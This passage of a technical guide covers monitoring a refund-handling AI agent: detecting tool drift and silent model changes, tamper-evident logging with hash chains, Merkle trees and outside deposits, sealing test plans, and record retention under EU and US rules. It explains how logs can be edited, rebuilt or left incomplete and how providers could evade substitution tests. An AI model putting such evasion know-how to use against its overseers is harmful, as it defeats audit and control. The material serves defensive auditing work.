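An agent can get worse even if nobody has changed its prompt or model. Suppose the shop's order database starts returning the dispatch date in the field that used to hold the delivery date. The lookup still works, so telemetry shows no error, but the agent now starts the 30-day refund period too early and refuses valid requests. The shop can detect this by repeating old lookups for closed orders, whose delivery dates should never change.

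*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agent skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse. It distinguishes eight kinds of change, including moved web addresses, new data formats, different login methods and updated software packages. The paper's program, SkillGuard, extracts the assumptions a procedure depends on and checks only those. For instance, it checks a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment.

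The distinction greatly reduced false alarms. Checks that probed values regardless of their purpose had a false-positive rate of 40%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed, and with the best of five language models it found 76% of known changes. Identifying the failed assumption also made repairs easier. A model given that information fixed the skill at the first attempt 78% of the time, compared with 10% when told only that the skill was out of date.

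The team built the benchmark behind these results, and a language model generated 174 of its 281 harmful changes. The repair test for replaced values checked only that the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which doesn't prove that the procedure works. The study also doesn't estimate how often tool changes cause failures in live agents. The refund shop should list what the agent assumes about each tool, such as the meaning of a date field or the currency of a payment, and check that list every week.

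### Changed models behind the same name

Chen and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence that hosted models change by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the 1,000 numbers tested were prime, but the June version of GPT-4 called almost all 1,000 composite. It also stopped writing out its reasoning, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. OpenAI openly offered these as different versions, so the study shows how much an update can alter behaviour, but not that a model changed secretly.

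The reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour that Kaplan cites is a more recent case. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 long conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories with the model "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025, and compared them with another project's results from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in testing methods is a less likely explanation. However, 14 conversations are a small sample, and OpenAI may point a name ending in "latest" at a newer model.

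A dated model name is safer, but the configuration behind it can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration behind each answer. Even the most stable dated model returned 37 different codes in 11,600 answers, and another returned 163. The codes show that the serving set-up varied, but not that the answers got better or worse. OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, so the refund shop can log it where available but should not depend on it.

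Changes to how a model is served can do harm even if the model stays the same. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server, so some users were affected far more than average. Anthropic had made the load-balancing change itself but did not immediately connect it with the rise in complaints.

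### Testing whether the model is the same

Researchers look for statistical patterns in a model's answers, because the name a model gives when asked is weak evidence of its identity. One approach uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and tests whether the average log-probabilities have shifted. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

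*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method searches for prompts on which two answers are almost tied at the lowest randomness setting. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so one of the answers stops appearing.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The test compares this pattern with a stored one from a trusted source and combines the results from five prompts into one approximate p-value.

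*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the harder case where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look unusual.

| Test | What it needs | Cost | Main limit |
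|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Only 23% of the endpoints they reached supplied them |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Text | About $0.52 a year for hourly checks of cheap models | No near-tied prompts found for about a fifth of endpoints |
| Miao and colleagues | Text and a trusted reference | 250 requests, $0.003–0.048 | Changed settings can also trigger it |
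| *API-TAIL* | Text and the model's weights | 200 requests, under $0.16 plus computing time | Unusable for closed models |

Field results suggest that changes are fairly common at some providers. The log-probability team checked 189 endpoints (each a specific model at a specific provider) hourly during parts of a period of more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that serving configurations can vary without detectably changing the answers. The team had no confirmed list of changes to check its findings against, and the providers it contacted either did not reply or would not give details.

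The test based on near-tied answers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, where the provider had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different model. The team chose inexpensive endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the leading closed models.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. When a tenth of requests went to another model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but in one set-up it never detected a switch to an older release of the same model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints with no substitution.

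The refund shop has no access to its model's weights, so the method from Miao and colleagues suits it best. The shop could record a reference pattern in the first baseline week and repeat the test with identical settings after every drift alarm. Testing every week instead would add more false alarms. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model.

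A positive result shows that the service has changed, but not that the change affected refunds. If the vendor still offers the old version, the shop can run both versions on its saved cases. If not, it has only the old version's stored answers from earlier Monday runs. In that case, it can report that the service changed and its answers to the saved cases got worse between the same two dates, but it should call the vendor's update only a probable cause.

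## Showing that records have not been altered or left out

The refund shop holds almost all the evidence about its own agent. Its staff run the servers that store the traces, the grades and the baseline record, and some staff can edit any of these files. If the review goes badly, the shop may have to switch the agent off. A reviewer therefore has to consider that somebody may have changed the records to make the agent look better.

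*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers four things that someone in control of an agent's log can do: edit entries, delete them, reorder them, or show different versions of the log to different people. A tamper-evident record lets a reviewer detect these actions but doesn't prevent them.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. It protects records from accidents and from most employees, but not from an administrator who can remove the restriction. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the append-only log, a reviewer still has to trust the operator.

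A hash chain lets the reviewer check the entries themselves for alterations. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. Most of the systems described here use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests and is designed so that nobody can find two files with the same digest. In a chain, the program calculates each digest from the current record and the previous digest, so every digest depends on all the records before it.

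The next example uses a toy hash function simple enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous digest by 31, starting with 1 for the first record, adds the amount in the current record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. In this invented run, the agent asked to refund $240, an employee approved only $140, and the agent paid $240. Somebody then tries to hide the breach by changing the approved amount in the record to $240.

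| Record (invented) | Original amount | Original digest | Amount after the edit | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval requested | $240 | 271 | $240 | 271 |
| 2. Approval given | $140 | 565 | $240 | 665 |
| 3. Payment made | $240 | 806 | $240 | 915 |

For record 2, the original calculation is 31 × 271 + 140 = 8,541, which leaves a remainder of 565. If the forger changes only the amount, verification fails at record 2, because the reviewer calculates 665 but finds 565 in the file. If the forger also replaces 565 with 665, verification fails at record 3, where the reviewer calculates 915 but finds 806.

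The toy function is not secure, because an approval of $1,137 would give the same digest as one of $140. The procedure is the same with SHA-256. The test program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts its chain from the fixed word "GENESIS", and its verifier reports the position of the first mismatch.

### Rebuilding the chain

The forger can also replace 806 with 915. The whole chain then verifies, and nothing in the file shows that the employee approved only $140. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this, because the hash function is public.

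Digital signatures make it harder for outsiders to pass off a rebuilt chain as the original. The holder of a private key signs a digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't sign the rebuilt chain. But the refund shop has the private key, so it can sign a false chain itself.

Changing the keys regularly helps only partly. *VCT* (2026) describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey in which the key changes as the log grows, so someone who takes over the server today cannot alter yesterday's entries without detection. But an operator who kept a copy of every key from the start could still alter them undetected.

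The shop can rule out a later rebuild only by giving a digest to someone else first. If it e-mailed the digest 806 to the reviewer on the evening of the run, the reviewer would notice that the rebuilt chain's digest, 915, did not match. The reviewer would not need to see any records until the review.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking only a few runs, because the reviewer has to work through every later entry to connect an old run to the latest digest. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program calculates a digest for each record, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until a single digest, called the root, remains.

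An **inclusion proof** shows that a record belongs to the tree. With four records, the reviewer can check record 3 using only the digest of record 4 and the combined digest of records 1 and 2. For the refund agent's 4,000 weekly runs, a proof contains 12 digests, or 384 bytes, and reveals nothing readable about other customers. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events in which a proof takes 3 KB. In a simple chain of the same length, checking a randomly chosen event would take about 40 million digests on average, or more than 1 GB.

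A **consistency proof** shows that a newer version of the log begins with an exact copy of an older one. If the reviewer has the root from the end of March and receives another at the end of April, a short list of digests can prove that nobody changed, removed or inserted any March records between those dates.

Both proofs are already widely used for website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm a site's identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* sets out a protocol for public logs of these certificates. Anyone can audit the logs and use them to check on the companies that issue certificates.

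### Trusted timestamps and outside deposits

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines a way to prove that a file existed before a given time. The shop sends a digest of the file to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the file. The signed reply does not prove that the file's contents were true.

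The shop should deposit the number of records along with the digest, because a valid chain stays valid when its end is cut off (*BioFirewall*, 2026). *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that its log revealed edited entries and forged signatures but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by making changes at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events.

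| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With outside deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changed order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second version of the log | None | None | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to reveal them. These results mostly confirm that the design works as intended, since the simulated forger did not rebuild the trees. An operator who rebuilt them would go undetected without an outside deposit.

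The longer the time between deposits, the more records the operator can still alter. With one deposit a day, the refund shop could alter up to a day's records, or about 570 runs, before the next deposit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safeguard for robots, suggests that high-risk systems could make a deposit after every privileged action.

An outside party such as the reviewer, a time-stamping authority, a public log or a blockchain can hold the digests. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 1,000 deposits would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral intermediary. The refund shop already has a reviewer, so a daily e-mail with a timestamped digest is enough. The shop still has to keep the records, because nobody can recover them from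 a digest.

### The integrity scale and the cost of sealing

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | What the refund shop could still do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Edit anything |
| 1 | Append-only | Remove the restriction, then edit |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Rebuild the chain |
| 3 | Signed | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |

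The last column assumes that the shop controls the storage and the keys and has deposited nothing with an outside party. The scale is useful for comparing software, but it leaves out outside deposits, which matter most when the operator is under review. A Level 2 log whose digests go to the reviewer every day is better evidence that the shop's own staff have not tampered with the records than a Level 3 log kept entirely in-house.

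Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three offered the basic protection of an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 did not. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another vendor also found no framework whose records an outsider could check this way.

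Protecting records adds too little delay to justify leaving them unprotected. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their own group's program, which intercepts each tool call, checks it for signs of risk, applies the operator's policy and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, they report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The refund run for the headphones made about seven tool calls, so Aegis would have added roughly 60 milliseconds to a run that lasted nearly seven minutes.

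The 8.3 milliseconds include a trip to a server and the policy check, so sealing alone takes less time. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), one signature took 0.023 milliseconds and checking it took 0.067 milliseconds. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per event. It also stored 240 bytes more per event than a plain log, which would add about 10 MB a week for the refund agent's roughly 40,000 weekly events.

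### What a valid seal cannot prove

A seal shows that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but it can't prove that the software recorded every event, that an entry was true when written, or that a grade was right.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false. They added one to the log of aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made the software leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

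Records can be incomplete even when nobody has been dishonest. When a model sends SWE-agent several tool calls in one reply, the software rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified software, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made. All 19 looked complete, and signing them would have made them look more trustworthy.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that sealing an operator's own log cannot establish that the log is complete. The proof compares two histories. In one, the agent took only the logged actions, all of which followed the policy. In the other, it also took an action that broke the policy, and the operator never recorded it. The sealed log is identical in both cases, so no test of that log can tell them apart.

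A claim is therefore easier to disprove than to support. Suppose the shop claims that it made no large payments without approval. A single large payment in the provider's ledger disproves this if the approval log is complete and contains no matching approval. To support the claim, the reviewer needs an outside record in which every large payment would appear.

Sealing does not correct grades either. If a grader marks a wrongful refusal as correct, the chain preserves the mistake. But the shop can seal the first grader's marks before the second grader starts, which shows that the first grader did not later change them to match the second grader's.

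### Records outside the agent's control

The most direct way to check an agent's log is to have a second program record what the agent does. Dai and colleagues ran agents in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of the agent software's actions and the messages between the software and the model. They then compared this ledger with the agent's log. Entries found only in the ledger had been left out of the log, and entries found only in the log were false.

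In a test whose rules the team had fixed before the records existed, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading did much worse on a different set of 115 altered records. Human readers detected 37% of the alterations, and two of the three language models detected 49%. The third detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records as altered. The comparison works only if the second recorder is independent, because an operator who controlled both could falsify both.

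Separating duties inside the company makes the evidence harder to falsify. The refund shop's security team could run the second recorder and hold the signing keys, while the team that runs the agent could only add entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which authorisation and logging run on a different machine from the agent, and the agent holds no keys. A single employee could then no longer falsify the evidence, but the two teams have the same employer and could still do it together.

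Counterparties have less reason to help the shop. Besides the payment ledger used for reconciliation, the reviewer could ask the model vendor for its stored copies of requests and answers. In the test by Dai and colleagues, these copies matched the outside ledger exactly.

Customers could also hold evidence that a run was recorded. In the website-certificate system, a log issues signed timestamps as receipts. According to a draft of the protocol, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide it is evidence that the log operated incorrectly. The refund agent's software could add a similar receipt to its first message to each customer. If the shop later deleted a run, it could not provide the proof when that customer demanded it. This would expose a deletion only if the customer kept the receipt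 and asked for proof.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. A reviewer could then check that the gateway matched a published version that records every call. They leave this for future work and note that someone with a stolen key could still defeat the protection.

### Sealing plans and code before the results

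The shop can protect its baseline and test plan the same way it protects its traces. It calculates the digest of the finished file, obtains a timestamp and sends both to the reviewer. When it later hands over the file, the reviewer recalculates the digest. If someone had raised the limit for the cumulative sum from 2.5 to 3.5 points after a near miss, the digests would differ.

| What the refund shop seals (invented) | Deadline | What this prevents |
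|---|---|---|
| Failure definition, baseline dates and exclusion rule | Before the first baseline case | Choosing a convenient period |
| Signed baseline record | Before anyone grades a later week | Changing the 4.0% |
| Test plan | Before the first comparison | Moving an alarm limit or margin |
| Analysis code | Before the first grades arrive | Trying several calculations and keeping the best |
| List of the week's closed cases | Before the random draw | Removing awkward cases |

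The reviewer should choose the seed for the random draw after the shop has sealed the list. If the shop chose it, staff could try hundreds of seeds and keep one that selected few of the cases flagged by the judge model. If staff knew the seed before they made the list, they could arrange the cases so that the draw missed the bad ones.

A timestamp alone does not prove that the shop had only one plan. The shop could write ten plans with different alarm limits, get a timestamp for each, and later show the reviewer only the one that gave the best result. The time-stamping protocol doesn't identify who requested a timestamp, so the reviewer could not use it to find the other nine. The shop should therefore file every plan with the reviewer under a version number, and the reviewer should accept only plans filed this way.

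The reviewer also has to confirm that the results came after the plan. The payment provider's dates can show this for refunds, but dates in the shop's own traces are only as reliable as the shop's clock.

Running the same code with a different version of a statistics library can change the result, so the refund shop should seal its package versions, settings and any random seed for the bootstrap together with the code. Zhao and colleagues published an analysis with the exact version of every software package it used, and running it in a fresh installation reproduced the full output exactly. If the shop later finds a mistake in the sealed code, it can fix the mistake, but it should seal the new version and report the results from both.

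## Deciding what to keep and for how long

Suppose the refund shop measured a four-week baseline in January and set its storage to delete every trace after six months. In September the failure rate rises, and the reviewer suspects that the graders have become stricter. To check, people would have to regrade January cases alongside September ones, but the last January trace was deleted at the end of July. The shop still has a signed file showing 64 failures in 1,600 cases, and its digest matches the one the reviewer received, which proves that nobody has changed the figure. But without the traces, nobody can check whether the figure was right.

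The shop would also be unable to have a new judge model grade the old cases, or to enlarge the baseline sample.

### How long a baseline needs its raw data

Every comparison uses the baseline as well as the newer data, so a reviewer who wants to recompute the latest comparison needs the raw data behind both. The baseline's data therefore have to outlast every comparison made with it, plus the time for review and dispute:

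**earliest deletion date = last comparison with the baseline + time for review + time for dispute**

The shop's actual baseline ran from 2 March to 26 April 2026, and the shop will compare the agent with it until the agent retires. Suppose the agent retires on 30 June 2028, the reviewer needs six months for the final report, and people who relied on the report can challenge it for another two years. The shop would then have to keep the baseline data until the end of December 2030, when the oldest trace would be almost five years old. Under a six-month limit, the shop would have deleted that trace in September 2026.

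A fixed period counted from the day of the run can't solve this, because nobody knew in April 2026 when the shop would retire the agent. The period has to start when the data is last used. Many storage systems can only delete files automatically after a set number of days, so the shop should move baseline data to a separate store without automatic deletion.

Data from later weeks can be deleted sooner. Data from a week in the third quarter are used in the weekly alarm, the four-week report and the equivalence test at the end of the quarter, and then the period for review and dispute begins.

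### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets retention rules for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second is AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A refund agent probably belongs to neither group, so the Act sets no retention period for its traces. That could change if the shop also let the agent assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

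The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or have it developed and release it under their own name, from deployers, which use one. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical and quality-management documents available to authorities | 10 years from release or first use |
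| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose warrants, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose warrants, and at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance | The system's lifetime |

Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events throughout its lifetime, but it doesn't set how long the logs must be stored. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the database searched and the people who verified a match. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires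 for AI agent logging* notes that the law prescribes no format or fields for agents. The unfinished logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 may eventually help to fill this gap.

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months. Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) uses the same wording for providers. Neither article mentions baselines, but *Article 72* (European Commission) requires providers to monitor performance throughout the system's lifetime, in enough detail to evaluate whether it still complies. A provider that always deletes logs after six months will struggle to show that a three-year-old hiring agent works as it did in its first months.

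The ten-year rule covers documents, not logs, so it does not solve this problem. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality-management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessment bodies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. In year eight, an authority could therefore read how the provider planned to measure performance but have no data to recompute a result.

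Both log duties also cover only logs under the company's control. If a software supplier holds a hiring agent's logs, the contract should specify who keeps them and for how long.

### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems and from **2 August 2028** for Annex I products. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and national authorities.

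The amending regulation left Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 unchanged. It replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 72, so the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027 and no longer has to impose a binding one.

Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, and that chapter's starting date did not move. Digital Policy Alert therefore dates the monitoring duty from 2 August 2026 and the log duty in Article 19 from 2 December 2027. In practice, the monitoring duty can hardly bind providers before the later dates, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers must monitor against do not apply until then.

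Other changes also affect what operators should keep:

- **Systems already in use.** The high-risk rules will cover a system released before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator that relies on this exemption should keep dated configurations and change logs for as long as it does so. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
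- **Annex I products.** By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent product-safety rules can limit some of the Act's duties. These could include Articles 12, 18 and 19, but not 26 or 72.
- **Machinery.** Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write rules reflecting Articles 19 and 72 into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
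- **Fines.** The Commission's AI Office can impose fines on the operators it supervises for up to five years after an infringement ends. An operator that deleted its logs after six months might then have little evidence for its defence.

Operators should check secondary summaries against the official text. For example, agentliability-eu.pages.dev attributes the six-month rule to Article 26(5), which covers monitoring, and adds a one-year minimum for public authorities that Article 26 does not contain. The Article 19 page at artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the old date of 2 August 2026, although its Article 18 page has the new dates.

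### US broker-dealers

Some industries already have much longer retention periods. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The 2012 version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms to keep some records for six years and others for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) still gives three years as the general minimum for most business records.

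It's unclear how much of an agent's trace the rule covers. Saurack reports that, as of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, had stated whether a prompt or its output is a record. The dispute is over whether a prompt is more like an internet search, which firms have not had to keep, or a message to a colleague, which they have had to keep. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported in August that no retention requirements were specific to AI, but that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

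FINRA's *GenAI* states that the regulator's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and that using AI can trigger recordkeeping rules. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when, but it attaches no retention period to these suggestions. It also warns that complex, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace.

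Retention duties are clearest for messages to customers. Plyler (2025) writes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a retail or institutional communication, each with its own review and retention duties. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) write in *AI compliance* that it is hard to argue a firm need not capture its chatbot's exchanges with customers. The rules for internal agent activity are much less settled, they say. Output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that somebody edits and saves elsewhere may not be.

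Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* illustrates the risk with a hypothetical compliance officer who uses ChatGPT to draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. In the example, FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and to supervise the officer.

If the refund agent worked for a broker-dealer and refunded trading fees, its messages to customers would probably be records, and its approvals and payments might be too. It is unclear whether its internal model calls would count. Saurack recommends treating AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default. For an agent, that would mean keeping the whole trace for at least three years, because a reviewer couldn't tell whether a decision was right from the customer message without the lookups behind it.

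Under the EU AI Act, banks and other financial institutions with internal-governance duties must keep the logs of high-risk systems as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

### The duty to delete personal data

Refund traces contain names, addresses, purchases and sometimes explanations involving illness or family trouble. Keeping everything forever would make the reviewer's work easier, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require. The AI Act does not override this limit. Under its articles on logs, the six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

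datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal starting point for retention schedules. This helps an operator of a high-risk system to justify the first six months. To justify a longer period, the operator needs a specific reason, such as a baseline still in use. The refund shop can't rely on the AI Act even for the first six months, so it has to write down a purpose for each kind of record from the start. "Might be useful for an audit" is too vague, whereas "needed to regrade the baseline sample while the shop still reports against it" gives both a purpose and an end date.

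The amended AI Act allows companies, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The GDPR's limit applies to identifiable data, so the shop can often keep the evidence and remove the identities. The table shows four ways to do this and what a later reviewer would lose with each.

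| Method | Can a reviewer regrade the case? | Can a reviewer find a named customer's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities from traces | Yes | Only with the table that links codes to names |
| Redact the text | Only if the facts behind the decision remain | Only if an order number or similar link remains |
| Encrypt, then destroy the key | No | No |
| Delete the content and keep the digest | No | Only if the customer supplies an exact copy |

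**Separating identities** from the traces hinders the reviewer least. The shop replaces each customer's name and account number with a random code and stores the table linking codes to customers elsewhere, under another team's control. Each customer should keep the same code in every case, because the cluster bootstrap has to group cases by customer. While the table exists, the shop can still identify its customers, so it should treat the coded traces as personal data. Even if the shop destroys the table, the traces may still be personal data, because a customer's message may contain a name or an unusual story.

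**Redaction** removes such details but can remove the reason for a decision too. Suppose the refund policy allows late returns after a hospital stay, and a customer mentions one. If software deletes the sentence as health information, a grader will see a late return with no excuse and may mark a correct refund as a failure. The shop could replace the sentence with "accepted reason for late return", but the reviewer would have to trust whoever made the replacement. Before the shop deletes the originals, a second person should compare a random sample of the redacted traces with them.

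Redaction also breaks a seal that covers the whole trace. To avoid this, the shop can calculate a digest for each field and combine those digests into one for the trace. If it later removes a field but keeps that field's digest, it can still verify the rest of the trace.

**Key destruction** is useful when copies exist in many backups. The shop encrypts each trace with a separate key and later destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The hash chain remains intact if it covers the encrypted text. A year's 208,000 keys of 32 bytes each would take less than 7 MB. The method fails if somebody has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted export, and accidentally losing a key destroys the evidence it protects.

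**Keeping only a digest** lets the reviewer confirm that a record existed and check someone else's copy against the digest. But a digest can reveal simple contents. A refund of up to $1,000 has only 100,000 possible values in cents, and a computer can calculate the digest of each one in less than a second. The shop should add a long random value to each record before calculating its digest, and delete that value along with the record. After that, nobody can guess the contents, but the reviewer can check a customer's copy only if the customer also received the random value.

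All four methods preserve the failure rate if the shop keeps the grades in a separate list without names. The reviewer can recalculate the rate from that list but can no longer check the grades of deleted cases. Suppose 40 customers in the baseline sample have their data erased, and graders had marked six of their cases as failures. The rate is still 128 out of 3,200, or 4.0%. The true rate could be anywhere from 3.8%, if all six failures were grading mistakes, to 5.1%, if the other 34 cases were also failures. The shop should report this range, since customers who ask for erasure may differ from the rest. It should keep the 40 cases in the sample, because dropping them would change the rate to 3.9% and make the signed figure impossible to reproduce.

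### A retention schedule for the refund agent

This schedule assumes that customers can dispute a refund decision for one year. It still allows six months for review and two years for challenges to a report.

| Record (invented) | Keep until | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces, including ungraded baseline cases | 12 months after the run | 42 GB a year |
| Graded traces from later weeks | 30 months after the end of the quarter | 4.2 GB a year |
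| Graded traces from the baseline | 30 months after the last comparison with it | 0.64 GB |
| Case lists with grades and selection chances, without names | 30 months after the last comparison that uses them | About 40 MB a year |
| Approval and payment fields for large baseline refunds | 30 months after the last comparison with the baseline | A few MB |
| Weekly totals | No fixed limit, as they contain no customer data | Under 1 MB |
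| Baseline file, test plans and change log | As long as any result that depends on them | A few MB |
| Analysis code, package versions and agent configurations | As long as any result that depends on them | Varies with the software |
| Incident records, with the traces involved | Five years after the incident closes | Varies with the incidents |

The sizes assume that an average trace is 200 kB. The agent handles 208,000 cases a year, so it produces 41.6 GB of traces annually. Once the oldest traces start to expire, the shop would hold about 50 GB at any time. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs about $1.25 a month. Even if traces were ten times as large, storage would cost about $12.50 a month. Monitoring tools that make every trace searchable usually cost much more than plain storage, so the shop can keep three months of traces there and move older ones to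 a cheap archive. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason for this shop to delete its baseline, and the main reason to delete anything is privacy.

The hardest choice is whether to keep the 28,800 baseline cases that nobody graded. They would take up only 5.8 GB, and keeping them would let the shop enlarge its baseline sample later. But they contain the personal data of thousands of customers, and the shop may never need them. Under the schedule, the shop has 12 months to decide whether 3,200 graded cases are enough. After that it can't add more, and the baseline will never reliably reveal a rise of less than about 1 percentage point.

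The approval and payment fields have their own row because the baseline counts large payments without approval across all 32,000 cases, and the graded sample alone can't reproduce that count. Keeping the order code, amount, approval and payment for each of the about 3,200 large refunds is enough to repeat the check without keeping anyone's messages.

Files must also remain usable. By 2030 the analysis code may no longer run on the software then in use, so the shop should store the packages as well as their version numbers, and repeat the calculation once a year. The shop can't store the vendor's model, so if the vendor withdraws it, the recorded answers will be the only remaining record of how the agent behaved.

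### Legal holds

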